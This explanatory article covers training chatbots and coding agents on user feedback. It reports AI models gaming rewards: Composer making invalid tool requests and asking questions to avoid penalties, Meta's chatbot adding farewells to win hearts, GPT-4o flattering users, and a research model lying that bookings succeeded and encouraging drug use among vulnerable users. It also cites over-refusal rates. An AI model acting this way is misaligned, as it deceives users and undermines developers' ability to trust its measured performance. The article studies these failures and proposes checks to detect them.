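A weak agent needs a strict judge because most of the reactions it gets are to failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time gets fairly clean lessons with either a strict or a lenient judge, but it would lose about nine good lessons in every 100 attempts with the strict one. A company could therefore start with a strict judge and relax it as the agent improves, although Kongsilp didn't test this.

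The effect of a bad lesson is clearest on the first night of training, because all the agents start at about the same level. Across the three versions of the reaction model, seven of 20 runs trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven had final scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it never received a lesson. Kongsilp also found a strong negative correlation across 97 runs between the share of failures among the lessons and the final score (−0.81, where −1 would be perfect). This is weaker evidence, because an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

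With the third version, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after 14 days, close to the 63 scored by agents that learned from the benchmark's scoring. The fifth run collapsed after one misread reaction. The other four then fell to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60. No more than 10% of their lessons were failures, so bad lessons don't seem to explain the decline.

These agents received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the agents that learned from the benchmark's scoring, and they learned from only 10 to 13% of their successes. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but agents in the earlier experiment had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting agents that learn from the benchmark's scoring to two lessons a day.

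### When the user can't see the result

A reaction can be clear and still be wrong, because the user may not know whether the task succeeded. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a simulated customer service desk where the agent changes flight bookings and shop orders. The benchmark checks the company's database, which the customer can't see. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer called the outcome perfect and thanked the agent. The reaction model scored this 100, which correctly reflected what the customer said.

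About 80% of the lessons in these runs were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. The larger agent's success rate on all test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Before training, the reaction model detected approval in 6% of the successful airline conversations and 30% of the failed ones, so approval from an airline customer was evidence of failure. This may be partly because success on airline tasks sometimes requires the agent to refuse a request.

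Accurate lessons didn't solve the problem either. When lessons were selected using the benchmark's own scoring, the larger agent's success rate still fell, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the agent succeeded most often. It became somewhat better at airline tasks and worse at helping customers with phone problems, which it never practised. Each condition had only three runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but abstaining may carry another risk, which is that the remaining lessons come mostly from certain kinds of task.

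All the users in these experiments were simulated, and real people may be more or less polite. A company could rely less on what users say. For example, a chatbot that cancels flights can check that the booking was cancelled before it treats a thank-you as a success. Kongsilp proposes learning from later actions such as returns, edits and cancellations, which don't depend on politeness but can be ambiguous in other ways.

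*Vela* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, trains a language model to use part of a person's history on a social media platform to predict or explain what they did next, without interpreting their actions as approval. On new users, this raised the model's score from 51.5 to 63.0 on the team's own test, but it barely improved predictions of purchases on a separate test. Some of the gain may come from the much larger model that wrote the training answers. When the model learned from its own best answers instead, with an eighth of the data, its score rose by only two points. A model trained this way may have learned more about its users, but its developer still has to decide which replies count as good.

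### Cursor's rewards for code suggestions

Cursor trains directly on what programmers accept and reject. Its Tab feature suggests changes to code as the programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept one. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described training it with a reward for each possible result:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
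| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The programmer rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only if p is more than 25%, so the model gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with a better chance than that. A company that wanted a threshold of 50% could use rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. Cursor's actual rewards are more complicated and also account for the size of a suggestion.

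Cursor trains the model with a reinforcement learning method that needs data from the current version, so it keeps releasing updated versions to users. Releasing one and collecting enough responses for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which is possible because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before if they worked the same amount. The main benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The post doesn't report whether the accepted code was any better.

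These rewards also treat every acceptance as approval and every rejection as disapproval, although programmers sometimes accept code just to read it, or type past a suggestion without looking at it. The definition of a rejection matters too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which tried to reproduce the method, counted a suggestion as rejected if the programmer made another edit or didn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who spent eleven seconds reading a suggestion before accepting it would count as rejecting it. The project had too few users to test this rule, so its published results are based on an AI judge's scores of the suggestions.

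### Learning from a coding agent's users

In March 2026 Cursor extended this kind of training to Composer, the model behind its coding agent, which can edit files and run commands by itself. Jackson and colleagues reported that, in live comparisons, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, and the post gives no margins of error.

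Keeping suggested code is better evidence of approval than pressing Tab to accept it, because the programmer has had time to run it. Cursor also evaluates its agent by measuring what fraction of the agent's code remains after fixed periods. It also has a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction.

Abstaining from training on some examples can also teach a model bad behavior, as it did with Cursor's Composer. Cursor originally discarded every example in which the agent made an invalid request to one of its tools, such as the one for reading files. Training discouraged failed attempts at hard tasks but not invalid requests, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by including those requests as negative examples.

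A similar problem arose with clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so the agent could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too often. The number of edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

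## Detecting that the assistant has learned the wrong lesson

Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues saw no sign of it in the reward. To catch reward hacking, a developer has to measure things that the training didn't reward.

### Hearts for saying goodbye

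Meta trained versions of its chatbot, Meta AI, to earn more "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. Han and colleagues chose hearts because there were enough of them, they correlated with long-term satisfaction, and their sentiment was "unambiguous". Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, while the same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. But people who like a product may both give more hearts and stay longer, so this doesn't show that getting a user to give more hearts would make that user stay.

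The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot. In every version, the reward weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and only the weight on hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
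|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The table doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues elsewhere put the largest fall in helpfulness at 16%. That percentage means little, because the score comes from a model that learned only which of two replies annotators preferred, so its zero point is arbitrary. If the scale works as designed, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the reply from the version without hearts about 56% of the time. Safety probably suffered because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success.

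The version with the highest weight also ended conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". It sometimes said goodbye in every reply, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition or visible reward hacking in the version with a weight of 0.1. But counting revealed a change that was hard to see by reading that version's replies, which contained "bye" almost three times as often as before. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

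These farewells contradict the claim that a heart is unambiguous. A heart is clearly positive, but it may be about the reply, the whole conversation or the goodbye. Han and colleagues themselves found that people often use hearts to end a conversation warmly, and that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Suppose a user gets an excellent birthday toast, thanks the chatbot, and puts a heart on its answer, "Enjoy the party!" In the reward model's training data, the farewell counts as a success and the toast is a reply without a heart, like more than 99% of all replies.

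The farewells can't explain most of the increase in hearts. Hearts rose from about 1 per 1,000 replies to 1.28, while replies containing "bye" rose from about 7 per 1,000 to 28. If the extra farewells got hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the overall rate by about 0.02 hearts per 1,000 replies, or 7% of the increase. The rest probably came from the more cheerful tone, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

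A company that checked only the predicted number of hearts would have approved this model. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. The prediction was also good for the version with the highest weight, whose score rose by a third while real hearts rose by 28%. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Han and colleagues advise using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high, which would allow a goodbye where the user expects one.

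### Four biases in thumbs-ups and other signals

Nie and colleagues ran into similar problems with CharacterFlywheel, the process Meta used to train 15 successive versions of its social chat model. They list four biases in reward models trained on user signals. The right-hand column gives a possible test for each.

| What users tend to do | What the reward model learns | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a thumbs-up from a clarifying question and give it to the final answer | To prefer long answers to questions | Compare scores for a question and a guess when the request lacks an essential detail |
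| Give a thumbs-up at the end, when replies are often flattering | To prefer flattery and farewells | Add "have a good night" to a reply in mid-conversation and see whether its score rises |
| React more positively in some kinds of chat than in others | To recognize the kind of chat | Measure accuracy separately within each kind |
| React according to their mood from earlier messages | To score the mood | Replace the last reply with a worse one and see whether the score falls |

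The third bias can make a useless reward model look accurate. Suppose half the ratings are for role-play and half are for generated images, and that 80% of the role-play ratings are positive but 30% of the image ratings are. A model that recognizes only the kind of chat will get 75% of the ratings right by always predicting positive for role-play and negative for images, although it can't tell a good reply from a bad one within either kind.

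Because of these biases, Nie and colleagues used the signals only to help rank candidate replies for the training data. They did not use them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, which can move the model towards whatever scores highest.

Rewards based on annotators' judgments can fail too. Meta's reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. Users' engagement then hardly changed on one measure and fell by 2.9% on another. Nie and colleagues concluded that the training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% over the previous version, and treat a rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of conversations, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within these limits and raised engagement again.

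A chatbot can also pick up a bad habit from the conversations used in training rather than from the reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis before the reward model scored a reply, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages. A developer therefore has to inspect the chatbot's replies as well as which replies the reward model scores highly.

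### When users like a harmful reply

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of truth or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

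This is evidence that the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can worsen sycophancy. OpenAI could have measured the ratings' effect directly by training the same update without them.

The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the model anyway. Thumbs ratings are among the measures OpenAI uses in such user trials, so it was partly checking the update against the same kind of signal it had trained on. Such a trial can confirm that users give more thumbs-ups, but not that the thumbs-ups mean what the company hopes. In its first statement,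 quoted in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

A direct test is to keep the facts the same and change the opinion the user expresses. For example, a tester could submit the same weak toast twice, once with "I wrote this and I'm proud of it" and once with "someone sent me this and I'm not sure about it". If the chatbot finds faults only in the second case, it is flattering the user in the first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that training on people's preferences can penalize accuracy when the truth contradicts what a user believes. It adds that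 larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring those beliefs.

Experiments had produced worse behaviour before OpenAI's update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from simulated users. In one task the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

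The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Mixing in safety training didn't reliably help either. In a task modelled on therapy, it left the harmful behaviour largely in place but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

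In the same therapy task, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes, such as a wish to take drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their wishes, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change. An average over all users would hardly change either, and a satisfaction survey would miss the problem because the harmed users were pleased, like the customers who thanked Kongsilp's agent for failures. Someone therefore has to read vulnerable users' conversations separately.

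The researchers simulated these users and designed some of them to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens with real people.

Later work with a mental-health chatbot shows how a harmful change can look like progress. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, predicted how users of the chatbot Ash would react to different replies. They then let simulated conversations run with whichever reply scored highest on a chosen signal. The table gives changes relative to choosing replies at random, in percentage points except for the last column:

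| Signal the system maximized | Predicted chance of returning | Messages agreeing with the chatbot | Messages showing distress | Words per user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | +1.03 | +7.34 | −1.80 | −2.85 |
| Signs of therapeutic progress, such as insight | +0.58 | −3.96 | +0.96 | +1.79 |
| Length of users' messages | −1.08 | −4.60 | +2.40 | +3.21 |

A company that maximized agreement would see more users return and fewer signs of distress. But users also wrote less, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that they were disclosing less distress rather than feeling better. Maximizing message length instead drew people into dwelling on their troubles. Maximizing a combination of 26 signals raised appreciation and positive feeling without significantly changing distress, and a model trained on that combination improved retention in a live test.

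When the researchers used the same combination as a reward in reinforcement learning, replies grew from 116 words to 253 without adding much content. Users also showed less insight and more disengagement. This supports Nie and colleagues' decision to use such signals only for ranking.

### Users who learn how the system reads them

A system can also learn the wrong lesson because users change their behaviour once they know what it records. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe two kinds of user. A naive user chooses whatever action is most enjoyable now. A strategic user chooses actions to maximize

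expected total payoff = expected sum of the payoffs from every item shown, now and later

where the later items depend on how the user thinks the algorithm responds. Suppose watching a cat video is worth 3 to someone who believes that it will fill their next ten recommendations with cats. If each of those would be worth 1 instead of 2, watching costs them 10 later, so they skip a video they would enjoy. (These numbers are illustrative.)

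To test whether people behave like this, Cen and colleagues recruited 750 participants to use a music player and analysed data from 657 of them. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, so differences between groups couldn't come from the music. The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time.

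Participants told that likes mattered used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that listening time mattered. Expecting recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure. However, hearing about likes didn't affect people who expected recommendations significantly differently from those who didn't, although they had the most to gain from using the buttons. Cen and colleagues suggest that some participants may have followed the hint without planning ahead, or planned ahead out of habit. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they try to influence real recommendation systems, some by using private browsing or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

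Li and colleagues' interviews with 34 users show that people can use many ordinary actions to influence their recommendations. Twenty of the users deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, 19 ran searches to change their feeds, 14 clicked on posts for the same reason, and 12 stopped using an app or switched to another. One user left an app so that the recommendations could "cool down". Another swiped past unwanted posts instead of marking them "Not interested" because she feared the mark would keep them from people who needed them. Most participants were aged 18 to 25, so these counts can't show how common each tactic is in general.

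One way to model this is with signalling games from economics, in which people act partly to show others what they are like. Li and colleagues summarize one by Haupt and colleagues, in which users first choose what to consume with later recommendations in mind, and the system then recommends items based on those choices. Cen and colleagues note that users in this model may exaggerate how they differ from others, which affects minorities most. For example, someone who likes both pop and jazz may play only jazz at first so that the service doesn't classify them as a typical pop fan.

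Records of how people behave under one system may not predict how they would behave under another. If a chatbot company announced that it counted regenerations as complaints, some users might press the regenerate button to teach the chatbot, while others might stop pressing it after good replies. The company could test this by telling a random half of its users, then comparing how often each half presses the button and how satisfied each half says it is. If the two halves are equally satisfied but press at different rates, the company has to re-estimate what a press means.

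### How to check what the assistant has learned

A company can begin by asking users about a random sample of the system's labels. Suppose it samples 200 presses of "regenerate" that the system recorded as complaints, asks each user why they pressed, and learns that 16 had no complaint. The estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 13%. If 800 answers showed the same error rate, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 10%. The company also needs to sample replies the system counted as good and replies on which it abstained, because dissatisfied users who pressed nothing don't appear among the complaints.

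The interval allows for chance but not for differences between people who answer and people who don't. To test for such differences, the company can pay a smaller random sample to reply and see whether the error rate changes. For tasks such as bookings, the company also has to check the result.

An overall error rate can also hide a serious problem with one kind of request. Suppose 50 of the 200 presses are on toasts, 150 are on factual answers, and all 16 errors are on toasts. The error rate for toasts is then 32%, with an interval of about 21 to 46%, while the rate for factual answers is probably below 3%. The company could keep learning from the factual answers and draw no conclusions from the presses on toasts. It should also compare error rates between new and experienced users, between languages, and between people who seem vulnerable and everyone else. It may need separate, larger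 samples for small groups.

To find out whether training on these labels helps, the company can randomly give some users the new model and others the old one, then survey a random sample of each group. The survey should include people who pressed nothing, and its answers shouldn't have been used in training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in satisfaction from 75% to 73%, the company needs about 7,500 answers from each group. If 2% of people answer, it has to ask 375,000 in each group. It should also check whether both groups answer at the same rate, because a more flattering model might make satisfied users more likely to respond. A second survey some weeks later could catch harms that take longer to appear.

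The company can detect some changes before release by testing the new model on a fixed set of requests. The set should include requests the chatbot should refuse, harmless ones that sound dangerous, ones missing an essential detail, and complete ones. The chatbot should often ask a question when the request is only "Write a toast for my friend", but not when it also gives the friend's name, age and hobbies and the preferred length of the toast. A model trained on hearts might ask too few questions about the first request, and one with Composer's incentives might ask too many about the second.

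Refusals of harmless and dangerous requests need separate counts too, because the total could stay the same while the former rose and the latter fell. Results can also depend on where the requests come from. Over the 15 versions of Meta's social chat model, unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% to under 5% in users' conversations but were still around 20% in internal ones.

Before testing, the company should decide which changes will stop a release and who has the authority to stop it. Otherwise it may let favourable user ratings outweigh its testers' doubts, as OpenAI did in April 2025.
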